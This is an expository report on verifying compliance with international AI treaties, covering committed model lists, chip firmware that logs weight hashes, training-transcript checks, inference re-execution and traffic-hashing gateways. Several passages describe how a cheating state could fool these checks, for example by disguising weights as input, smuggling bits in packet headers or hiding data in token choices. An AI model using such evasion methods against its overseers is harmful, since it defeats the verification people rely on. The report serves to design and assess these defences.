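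Rival states also don't have to trust the same hash function. The United States could choose SHA-3 and China could choose SM3, its national standard. If each entry included both hashes, a cheater would need two inputs that collide under both functions. The proof for one of the 40 models would double to 384 bytes. But secrecy would be weaker, because a flaw in either function might expose the entry. Philippe and colleagues therefore recommend more elaborate combinations, which keep each security property as long as one of the functions still has it.

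If doubts arose about a hash function, the state could commit to the same entries again with a new one, but only while the old function was still secure. Any entry it later opened would have to match both the old and new roots, so it could not use the change to swap entries. Renewal would not restore secrecy, because inspectors would still have the old hashes.

Future breaks in cryptography may come with less warning than the SHA-1 collision did, because AI models have started to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name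 the algorithms.

These discoveries may threaten the signatures on a chain of declarations more than the hashes inside it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) quotes no details from the companies, but reports that Mozilla understands the advance to affect at least one widely used system for public-key cryptography, which includes digital signatures. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signatures use, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought.

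If a signature scheme failed, an outsider could forge a state's declaration, or the state could disown a real one by calling it a forgery. Publishing every root on the day it was signed would help, since thousands of people would have copies. States could also sign with newer schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, examined a separate and so far theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of those standards. It recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that any one scheme is quick to replace. That would be sensible for a treaty too, since renegotiating one to change an algorithm could take years.

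### A model has no coordinates

The North Korean design can expose omissions because an analyst can read a building's coordinates off a satellite photograph, but a model has no such coordinates. Suppose a defector tells American officials that a company in Guizhou has trained a secret model on data about dangerous viruses. The officials could not work out from this tip which position in the tree to check. Even if China opened all 64 leaves and proved that it had listed 40 models, the United States could not use the tree to find out whether a forty-first existed.

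The hash of a model's weights is the closest substitute for coordinates. If the hash determines the path through the tree, each model has only one possible position, so the state cannot list the same weights twice with different test results and later reveal the more convenient entry. A 256-bit hash allows 2<sup>256</sup> positions, far too many to give each one a leaf, so the state builds only the branches that lead to its models. *SoK* (2023), a survey of tamper-evident logs, calls this structure a prefix tree.

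To prove that a model is absent from the list, the state follows the directions in the model's hash until they lead to an empty branch or a different model. In a tree of 40 models, this usually takes about six turns. An empty branch reveals slightly more than the inspector asked, because it shows that no listed model has a hash with the same first few digits. Zero-knowledge sets avoid this. As *Proofs of Zero Knowledge* explains, the state generates a false continuation of the branch that ends in an empty leaf, so the inspector cannot tell where the real tree stops. The version described there relies on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve, so its proofs of absence might become unreliable sooner than those from a tree of ordinary hashes.

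Inspectors who caught a state running an unlisted model might also want to convince other governments of this without revealing which model it was or how they had identified it. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) solves a similar problem for websites by letting a browser prove that a public log has left out a certificate it should contain, without disclosing which one. The proof is about 330 kilobytes and takes about five seconds to generate and three to check. A related kind of proof would let a state show that a running model is on its list without revealing which entry it matches.

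All of these proofs of absence start with a hash that the inspector already has. The inspector might compute it from weights a developer has published or from a file a spy or whistleblower has copied. But if the state has changed even one weight since the file was copied, it can truthfully prove that the copied version is not on its list while running an almost identical one.

Public logs of website certificates discourage omissions in another way. A certificate confirms a website's identity, and some browsers accept one only with proof that it is in a suitable log. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) notes that nobody has to trust the keeper of such a log, because anyone can check it. A website owner gains nothing by keeping a certificate out of the logs, since those browsers would reject it. Similarly, a treaty could require AI chips to run only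 weights that come with proof of listing. An unlisted model could not run on those chips, although it could still run on others.

States could also build a second tree, indexed by the serial numbers of their chips, in which each chip's leaf would list the models it was allowed to run. An inspector could pick any chip, read its serial number and demand the entry, much as the United States could name a point on the map of North Korea. The entry would show what the chip was allowed to run, but the inspector would still need to find out what was in its memory. If the chip had kept a reliable record of the hashes of its weights, the inspector could look them up in the tree of models, and any missing hash would reveal an undeclared model.

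## Chips that log hashes of the weights they hold

A committed list of models is of little use unless inspectors can find out which weights a state's chips have been using. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that chips log hashes of the weights they hold. Inspectors would later choose some chips at random, read the logged hashes, and ask the state to show which training run each hash came from.

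Shavit's aim was to catch large training runs that break an agreed rule, such as a limit on computation or a ban on certain data. He assumes that a state may want to cheat, but only if it can still appear to comply. Such a state cannot turn inspectors away, because they would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

### Taking a snapshot

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory. A model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80. Developers therefore split the weights into parts, called shards, and put them on different chips. Each training update changes every shard, so a shard's contents at any moment depend on all the training up to then.

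Firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, would take a weight snapshot in four steps:

1. At a random moment, it interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It copies the shard to long-term storage that the state controls.
3. It computes a hash of the shard.
4. It saves the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust, and stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.

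The moment has to be random because a state that knew it in advance could load harmless weights just beforehand. Saving the hash on the chip suits a data centre with no outside connection. In both versions the inspectors get only the hash, and the state keeps the shard.

In Shavit's examples, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average, so a training run with 31,700 chips would have one about every 27 seconds. Because the chips in a run constantly wait for one another, a delay on one chip can hold up the rest. If each snapshot held up the whole run for a second, the run would lose nearly 4% of its time. Shavit recommends taking snapshots as seldom as possible while still making sure that most chips in a large run will have logged one.

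### Inspecting a chip

Chips could report their logs over a network, and Shavit thinks this might deter most cheats. But a government has unlimited unsupervised access to its chips and may find a way to disable the logging or forge the results. Shavit therefore proposes physically inspecting the chips, since most attacks on a chip's hardware leave damage that is very hard to hide.

Inspectors would choose chips at random from a register of who owns them. They would compare each chip's serial number with the register to confirm that they have the right chip and that the state has not secretly sold it. They would then read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. They could do all this in the data centre, which saves money when several of the chosen chips are in the same building. A state that did not want foreign inspectors inside could remove the storage drives and send the servers to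 a neutral site.

### How many chips to inspect

A large training run uses thousands of chips, and a hash from any one of them can expose it. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors have to examine in each inspection period:

s ≥ [ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) · (1 − e<sup>−f·Tm</sup>)) ] · Tm / T

| Symbol | Meaning | Shavit's example | Larger example |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each period | About 5 | About 127 |
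| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 90% | 90% |
| H | Size of the run, in arithmetic operations | 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| a | Operations one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 | 365 |
| Tm | Length of an inspection period, in days | 30 | 30 |
| C | Chips in the pool that inspectors choose from | 100,000 | 20.2 million |
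| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The run needs H/(aT) chips, and dividing that number by C gives their share of the pool. The chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot during an inspection period is 1 − e<sup>−f·Tm</sup>, or about 95% here.

Shavit's example is a model with a trillion weights, trained with the same ratio of data to weights as Chinchilla. The training run would take 1.47 million chip-days, or about 4,030 H100s for a year. If the state owned 100,000 chips, the run would use 4% of them, and an inspector who picked one chip at random would have a 3.8% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. About 60 random picks a year would raise the chance of finding at least one snapshot to 90%.

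Suppose the world now has 20.2 million chips as fast as an H100, and somebody uses 10<sup>27</sup> operations for a forbidden run. The run would occupy 31,700 chips for a year, or 0.16% of the total, and inspectors would need to examine about 1,540 chips a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 a year, so two inspectors could do the work.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch through random inspection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and 32 chips could perform that many in a year. Finding those 32 among 20.2 million would take about 1.5 million inspections a year and some 1,500 inspectors, while the IAEA had 280 in 2021. Random inspection therefore suits agreements about the very largest runs. A limit as low as the draft's would need another method, such as the continuous monitoring it proposes.

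A state gains little by making a run shorter or longer. If it completed the 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days, it would need 128,600 chips. Inspectors would examine only 380 chips in that time, but each would be four times as likely to have taken part, so the chance of detection would still be 90%. Shavit finds that making a run up to 100 times longer, with proportionally fewer chips, lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Several countries could share a run so that each contributed only a few chips. To counter this, Shavit suggests that an international inspector treat all countries' chips as one pool, as in the larger example.

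If chips took snapshots a tenth as often, the number of inspections would rise from 1,540 to about 5,700. Taking snapshots ten times as often would reduce it only to about 1,470.

These figures depend on idealised assumptions. The register has to be complete, every chip has to run the logging firmware, and inspectors have to notice any tampering. The hardest requirement to meet is that inspectors recognise a snapshot from a forbidden run whenever they find one.

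The formula also assumes that chips always work at full speed. Real training runs are less efficient and need more chips, which makes them easier to catch. At 40% of full speed, the 10<sup>27</sup> run would need about 79,000 chips, and 620 inspections a year would be enough. But the calculation uses the H100's speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Some developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast, and catching a run at full 8-bit speed would take about 3,090 inspections a year.

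A snapshot from early in a run does not prove a violation, because the run had not yet passed the limit and the state could have stopped there. The 90% figure therefore applies to a run that reaches twice the limit. If inspectors want to be 90% confident of catching a run by the time it reaches 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the limit has to be half that, and the number of inspections doubles.

### Matching a hash to a training run

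Inspectors cannot tell from a hash how a state trained a model, or even whether the weights came from a large run or a small one. The state therefore has to supply the training transcript behind each hash, including checkpoints (copies of all the weights, saved at regular intervals) and the training data in the order it was used. To protect its secrets, the state at first gives the inspectors only hashes of these items.

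Suppose that inspectors read a hash from a chip in Guizhou, and that China attributes it to step 50,400 of a training run with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The check could go like this:

1. China produces the stored shard, and the inspectors confirm that its hash matches the one on the chip.
2. China loads checkpoint 50,000 and the data for the next 400 steps into a trusted cluster, a small, isolated set of computers that both sides trust.
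3. The cluster confirms that the checkpoint and data match the hashes that China supplied earlier, then repeats the 400 steps.
4. The cluster compares the relevant part of the result with the shard. If the difference is within an agreed tolerance, the shard passes.
5. The inspectors choose other segments of the run at random, and the cluster re-runs each one to see whether it leads to the next checkpoint.

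If the transcript passes, the same cluster can check it against the treaty by adding up the computation, searching a sample of the data for prohibited material, and testing the finished model. The inspectors learn only whether the run passed.

The check needs a tolerance because computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. A computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 typically gets 0.6000000000000001, while one that adds 0.2 and 0.3 first gets 0.6. Thousands of chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and the differences grow as training goes on. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training, points out that a few training steps can be reproduced, apart from these rounding differences, if the starting weights and data are fixed. Two whole runs from different random starting weights end in different but equally valid models.

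The noise is also why the state has to keep the original shard. A re-run produces only approximately the same weights, so their hash would not match the one on the chip.

Re-running a sample of segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, but it may miss a small number of false segments. As with missile identifiers, 45 random checks have about a 90% chance of finding a false segment if one in twenty is false, but only a 4.5% chance if one in 1,000 is false. One false segment could be enough to connect a forbidden run to an innocent beginning, so inspectors also need rules that make false transcripts hard to construct.

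### Proof of training transcript

Re-running segments of training comes from proof of learning. Shavit writes that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model. The real developer has the checkpoints and knows the order of the data, whereas a thief who copied the finished weights would have to make up both.

A treaty presents a harder problem because the cheating state did train the model, so it has the true transcript and can use it to construct a false one. It might also be willing to spend more on the false transcript than it spent on the training. Shavit calls a solution to this problem a proof of training transcript. It would consist of rules for how states train and report, and a test for inspectors to apply.

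The test should nearly always accept a true transcript. A transcript counts as false if its data or settings differ from the real ones by more than an agreed amount. The method is "J-efficient" if the test takes at most time J. It is "F-hard" if it takes at least time F to construct a false transcript that passes with more than an agreed probability. Inspectors want J to be small and F to be large enough to make cheating impractical.

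Shavit suggests two rules that might make F larger. The first, early commitment, requires the state to commit to its settings and all the training data, in order, before training starts. The chips log a hash of that commitment. To cheat, the state would need false data that led to the weights in a later snapshot. It cannot choose such data in advance, because it does not yet know what those weights will be or when a chip will take the snapshot.

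Under the second rule, the state would have to generate the starting weights, which are normally random, from a short number called a seed. It would use an agreed procedure so that inspectors could reproduce the weights. Without this rule, a state could divide a run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations into five shorter ones and claim that each began with fresh random weights, even if it began with a snapshot of a trained model. A treaty would still need to let developers continue training an existing model. The new transcript could then start from the last checkpoint of the old one, and inspectors would add up the computation from both.

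Inspectors have another advantage because the state must commit to a transcript without knowing how they will test it. They could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. They could also retest old transcripts years later with better methods.

Proof of training transcript was an unsolved problem in 2023. Researchers had already shown that false transcripts could pass the original proof-of-learning test, and nobody had a provably secure replacement. One general weakness is the tolerance, which lets a cheating developer change the training to some extent, and more so when the segments are longer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) concludes from such weaknesses that developers should commit to their data and the course of the training beforehand.

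### Progress by 2026

The problem remains unsolved, though researchers have made progress on parts of it. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that no technical means of checking developers' claims about training existed. Baker and colleagues still list testing for data and code designed to fool a partial re-run as an open research problem.

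*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance by measuring how much honest re-runs differ on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. It compares gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each weight, because the step that applies them can hide a manipulation. It also checks the whole spread of differences, since a single overall distance can miss a large change to a few weights. In tests, the older distance check became easier to fool as the segments between checkpoints grew longer, while the new check stopped every attack tried, even with segments of 2,000 steps.

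With the narrowest tolerance, up to 0.43% of honest steps failed the check. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an inspector who re-ran 45 segments would have about a one in six chance of wrongly failing an honest state. In their main attack tests, Su and colleagues made the tolerance three times as wide, and no honest segment failed. But when they reused a tolerance from one dataset on another, up to 1.1% of honest segments failed. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to respond to a first failure by re-running more segments, perhaps on another type of chip, before anyone made an accusation.

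Their method also assumes a commercial setting, in which a company trains models for customers and loses a deposit if a committee catches it cheating. A state with a secret military project might not care about the deposit. In most of the experiments, they fine-tuned small parts of existing models, the largest of which had 4 billion weights. The method also does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages that many training methods keep alongside the weights.

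*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that improves the record by adding an entry to a signed chain at every training step. Each entry commits to the data used and includes compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. The second fingerprint must match the first in the next entry, which makes it hard to slip in different weights between steps. The software also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that each followed the declared procedure. At that rate, it has a 1% chance of exposing a run with one false step and a 90% chance of exposing a run with 230.

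Liu and Sharma tested this method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, it lengthened training by up to 19% and used up to 11% more memory. It also caught undeclared additions to the training data that an earlier test, which needs less compute, missed. Shavit developed that earlier test with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud. It relies on the fact that models briefly memorize the examples they have just seen, so it can find traces of the declared data, but those traces don't rule out other data.

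For a treaty, the main weakness of this system is that the checking software runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot alter, copy or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they built it for, but a government's hackers could spend years studying the software on their own computers. A state might accept a similar record if trusted hardware produced it and inspectors repeated the steps on a trusted cluster.

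Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to eliminate the noise. If every chip calculated in a fixed order, a re-run would give exactly the same weights, and inspectors would not have to allow for small differences. In tests of a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, fixing the order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Training would be much slower with one common way of dividing a large model among chips, unless somebody writes new software for it. Their full design also requires the developer to commit to the data, starting weights and architecture before training, and adds an independent record of the traffic between servers. They estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems.

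That design would also replace the trusted cluster with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Existing proofs of this kind are far too slow for large training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning the natural place to start, because a developer can train a small add-on while the rest of the model stays fixed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of this kind of fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion weights.

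None of these experiments began with a hash from a chip's firmware, and none came close to the size of run that a treaty would cover. They make it more likely that inspectors could check an honest state's transcript with tolerable overhead, but they give much less reason to think that a determined government could not defeat the check. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and the prototypes are closer to 20%. Liu and Sharma's added up to 19% to training time, while Su and colleagues' added 14.3% to the total computation when a committee re-ran 5% of the segments.

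### Gaps in the design

Even with a perfect test for transcripts, the firmware must first find the weights. Different programs store them in different parts of a chip's memory, next to training data and temporary results. Shavit suggests logging the regions that the state says contain weights, along with a copy of the running code, so that inspectors can later check whether the code kept its weights there. Under a stricter option, chips would run only code approved by a server that the inspectors trust. This would give inspectors more certainty but delay every new program.

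AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish that work from training. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging. Shavit also wants to exempt chips for teaching and small research projects, where the burden of record-keeping would be too great. With these exemptions, the guarantee covers only the chips that a state allows inspectors to monitor.

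Even small exemptions could allow a large violation. If 1% of the 20.2 million chips in the earlier example were exempt, those 202,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 57 days. Inspectors would therefore need some other assurance about exempt chips, for instance that they lack the fast connections that large training runs require.

Older chips create a similar gap. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the design needs. Every chip sold without suitable firmware adds to the number that inspectors must adapt, replace or ignore. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated logging weights on chips as moderately feasible and expected development to take one to five years. They also described a separate secure processor that could sit beside an existing chip and take the snapshots, and thought one version could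 be ready in less than two years.

The transcripts need a lot of storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that keeping the last 100 steps of a model with 405 billion weights would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre. Keeping every step of a million-step run would take 810 petabytes. Keeping one checkpoint every 2,000 steps, as in the longest segments in Su and colleagues' cost estimates, would reduce this to about 405 terabytes but make each re-run take longer. These figures exclude the optimizer state, which is often several times as large as the weights. A country would also have to keep transcripts of its small runs, because without a transcript inspectors cannot rule out that a snapshot came from a large run.

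Reinforcement learning may be the most serious gap. A model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, so much of the training data does not exist until the model produces it, and a state cannot commit to that data in advance. Baker and colleagues consider another safeguard, putting the data in a random order that the state does not control, but it fails for the same reason. The problem has grown since 2023 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make their best models more capable.

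The state might partly solve this by committing first to the tasks and scoring rules, and then to each batch of attempts as the model produces it. The record in *Training Witnesses* already fixes each batch of data at the step that uses it. A cheating state would then have to fake attempts during training, before it knew which steps inspectors would choose. Inspectors would also need to repeat some attempts to check that the model had produced them. Liu and Sharma did not report a test of their system on reinforcement learning, and the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does not cover it yet.

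*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes avoiding transcripts by checking for a property that inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have. A data centre could then keep its actual work private while showing that it was not training a frontier model.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends against trying to build AI chips that rival states could both trust, partly because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex circuit contains no hidden flaws. Cankaya would instead attach simple devices called taps to the network cables of existing servers, to hash the data going in and out.

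In that plan, checking a chip's memory is optional. A device outside the server would request a random piece of the data that the state says is in memory, and time the response. Ordinary server memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds and the fastest storage drives in several microseconds, so a slow response would suggest that the data was somewhere else. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such a device can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network. The device would also have to sit very close to the memory, which makes it more expensive than a network tap. Taps are better suited to models in use than to training. The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a few hundred chips can run a model as a self-contained group, which keeps the heaviest traffic off the links that the taps have to cover.

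## Checking that a deployed system uses a declared model

Suppose a company in Guizhou runs a public chatbot, and China has declared that the chatbot uses model M, whose hash is on the committed list. American inspectors could check this in two ways. The company's computers could hash the weights as they load them and sign the result. Alternatively, the data centre could record every question and answer, and inspectors could use re-execution, which means running M on a random sample of the questions to see whether it gives the same answers.

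The evidence might support any of three claims:

1. **The answer is consistent with M.** M could have given it.
2. **M produced the answer.** The company did not write it with another model and then show that M could have given it.
3. **Nothing else ran.** The chips that served M did no other work.

Baker and colleagues call the first two properties "faithfulness" and "uniqueness". A declaration is faithful if rerunning the declared work gives the reported results. It is unique if nobody could, in practice, have produced it without doing that work.

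### Hashing the weights as they load

Baker and colleagues describe a system of workload certificates that relies on secure boot, a feature that lets inspectors confirm which system software a chip has started. Whenever the state loads a job, it declares to this software whether the job trains or uses a model, and which parts of memory will hold the weights and the users' data. The software compares these declarations with the code and data on the chips. It can determine whether they match, or sign a log for inspectors to test later on a trusted cluster.

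A certificate could include a hash of the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) outlines how this might work inside a company guarding against theft of its weights. The developer keeps a "model ledger", a Merkle tree with a leaf for each version of its models. Whenever a server loads a model into memory, it hashes the weights and checks that they are in the ledger. A logging device signs the hashes with a key that no other machine has. Under a treaty, the committed list would serve as the ledger, and inspectors could use the signed hash to find the matching entry directly.

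The weights in memory may not match the file on the list, even when the state is honest. Companies often store weights as 16-bit numbers and round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which changes the hash. The state would have to list the rounded version too, or let the trusted software hash the original and then round it.

A more serious problem is that a hash taken at loading covers only one part of memory at one moment. The company could load M, collect its certificate and then overwrite M with another model. Hashing again at random moments, as in Shavit's weight snapshots, would make this swap risky. The company could also leave M untouched and run a secret model from a part of memory that supposedly holds users' data. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could disguise the real weights as harmless input, so the software has to work out what the code does with each part of memory.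 They consider this an unsolved problem when the state tries to obscure its code.

The state might also delete an inconvenient certificate, so each chip could keep a count of the certificates it has issued and report the count with a signature. The signed report would include a fresh random number from the inspectors, so the state could not reuse an old report. Chips could also lose some of their functions unless they regularly received confirmation that their certificates had arrived. A state could also add chips that lack the logging software to a cluster, so compliant chips would request proof that neighbouring chips were running it.

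A chip's signed statements are no use as evidence if the state can make the chip sign false ones. Re-execution depends less on the state's chips because the check runs on other machines.

### A gateway that hashes the traffic

To repeat a computation, inspectors first need a record of its inputs and outputs that the state cannot change. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a gateway to create one. They have not built it, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

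A data centre receives users' messages encrypted, decrypts them and passes them to the chips. The gateway sits between decryption and the chips, where it can read the messages, and answers pass through it on their way out. The record is complete only if the chips have no other connection to the outside world, which inspectors would have to confirm by monitoring the building. If the state also encrypts traffic inside the data centre, the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the state keeps the keys for later checks.

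The gateway hashes the contents of data packets but not their headers, which contain technical details such as port numbers. A state could use the headers to smuggle out information, so the gateway rewrites some of them. For example, choosing between port 5000 and port 5001 conveys one bit, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. To generate random new values that neither side controls, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to send a message through their timing.

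Inspectors receive only the hashes. The fibre that carries them passes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that gives the state a copy of the signal, so the state can confirm that nothing else is leaving. Inspectors use another splitter to check that the state's equipment has not altered the hashes. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

The state has to store everything that went into the hashes for as long as inspectors may ask about it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the stored output of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A chatbot that sends one token at a time wraps each in about 200 bytes of formatting, so a year of output would fill 1,260 petabytes. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. If the state stored only the tokens, at three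 bytes each, and recreated the formatting when necessary, it would need about 19 petabytes. It would also have to keep the questions, software versions, random seeds and every set of weights it had used.

The number of packets in each hash is a compromise. One hash per packet would leave inspectors with up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year. One hash per month would take almost no space, but checking it would mean repeating a month of work. Hashing very few packets together is also insecure, because inspectors could work out their contents by trial and error. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

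Suppose that each hash covers 150 packets with one token apiece, and that M has just given two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. A challenge to that hash could go like this:

1. The inspectors choose the hash at random, after the gateway has recorded it.
2. The state looks up the two questions and answers and sends them to a secure verification facility, along with M's weights and settings.
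3. The facility hashes the weights and confirms that they match M's entry on the committed list.
4. It reassembles the 150 packets from the stored answers and confirms that they give the recorded hash. The state therefore cannot substitute different answers.
5. It runs M on the questions and compares the results with the stored answers.
6. It tells the inspectors only whether the record passed.

An AI agent would make the fifth step harder. It might call M hundreds of times inside the data centre, and use other software between calls, before anything reaches the gateway. The state would have to store each step in this chain so that the facility could repeat all of it.

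### How many records to challenge

If a share q of the records is false and inspectors challenge k of them at random, their chance of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>

If a fraction q = 0.001 of the records are false and inspectors challenge k = 3,200 records, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 0.04, so inspectors have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a data centre ten times as large needs about the same number of challenges.

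| False records | Chance of finding one with 3,200 challenges | Challenges needed for a 96% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 32,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 320,000 |

The 100,000 chips in the storage example produce about 17 trillion tokens a day, so even 0.001% of their output is 170 million tokens, or more than a thousand books. If cheating continued at that rate, inspectors who made 3,200 challenges a day would have a 62% chance of finding a false record within 30 days. But they would probably miss a state that used a forbidden model for one afternoon to design a weapon.

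Making thousands of challenges a day would not be expensive. Instead of generating each answer again, the facility can feed M the question and the recorded answer together and find out in one pass what M would have chosen at each point. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating an answer, and puts the price of generating text with modern models at a few dollars per million tokens. At 500 tokens each, 3,200 challenges would involve 1.6 million tokens.

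The formula assumes that every false record fails the re-run and every honest one passes. In practice, honest records often fail an exact comparison.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Re-runs of a chatbot's answers, like re-runs of training, differ because rounding makes the result depend on the order of the calculation. For a chatbot, that order depends partly on how many users' questions a chip is processing together, which changes from moment to moment. Different chips and software also divide up the work differently. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, the questions processed alongside it can also affect which parts a token uses. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one question asked 1,000 times. The model always took its top-ranked token, so none of the variation came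 from deliberate randomness.

Most chatbots add deliberate randomness as well. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. Without knowing the random numbers, an inspector can tell only that an answer looks like something M would write, which is weak evidence. Karvonen and colleagues tested a check that measures how surprising the tokens are on average, and defeated it by adjusting the randomness of a degraded model until the average looked right.

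The solution is to make the random numbers repeatable. The software generates them from a seed, and an inspector with the same seed can generate them again. In a common method called Gumbel-max sampling, the software calculates a total for each token i:

z<sub>i</sub> = l<sub>i</sub> + T · g<sub>i</sub>

Here l is the model's score, g is a random number generated from the seed, and T is the temperature, which sets the amount of randomness. The model outputs the token with the highest total. Suppose T is 1, M gives "river" a score of 5.0 and "stream" 4.2, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 1.4. The totals are 5.3 and 5.6, so M outputs "stream". An inspector whose chip computes the scores as 4.99 and 4.21 gets totals of 5.29 and 5.61, and so also gets "stream". Rounding changes the outcome only when two totals are nearly equal.

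The test in *DiFR* scores each recorded token by the gap between its total and the total for the inspector's own choice, up to a maximum. A token that matches the inspector's choice scores zero. If the record had said "river", the score would have been 0.32. The inspector averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on trusted hardware.

### Measured error rates

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on about a million tokens per setup. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Most of their tests involved the right model with the wrong settings. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

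The main tests did not include an unrelated model or a lightly retrained copy of M. An unrelated model would presumably be easier to spot than a rounded copy of M, but a lightly retrained copy might be harder.

The results also depend on which set-ups inspectors accept as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs on different chips, their standard test could no longer reliably detect a small increase in temperature on the 30-billion-weight model. One widely used software package, running the same model correctly, differed from the others about as much as the set-up with less precise working memory did, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison. A treaty would have to specify the permitted software and chips, because every variation that inspectors tolerate makes cheating harder to detect.

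Rinberg and colleagues measured how much information can still be hidden in a model's answers. They were concerned about an intruder who steals a model by hiding its weights in ordinary answers, encoding each bit in the choice between plausible words. A state could send out a secret model's work the same way. In the paper's design, a server logs every question, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server re-runs a random sample. The verification server labels each token safe, suspicious or dangerous, depending on how likely the token is under the seed and how highly the model ranked it.

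They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts. On the largest, an attacker who avoided detection was limited to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or one in a hundred, but its list of contributions gives it as 10<sup>−2</sup>%, or one in ten thousand. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure.

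A data centre can produce millions of tokens a second, so even one false alarm per ten thousand tokens would be a problem if each led to an accusation. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that did not match the re-run. They also tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rule labelled dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had left each operator to decide how to combine the labels, and had not proposed this method themselves. Over 250 honest answers, this method produced a false alarm at least 98% of the time.

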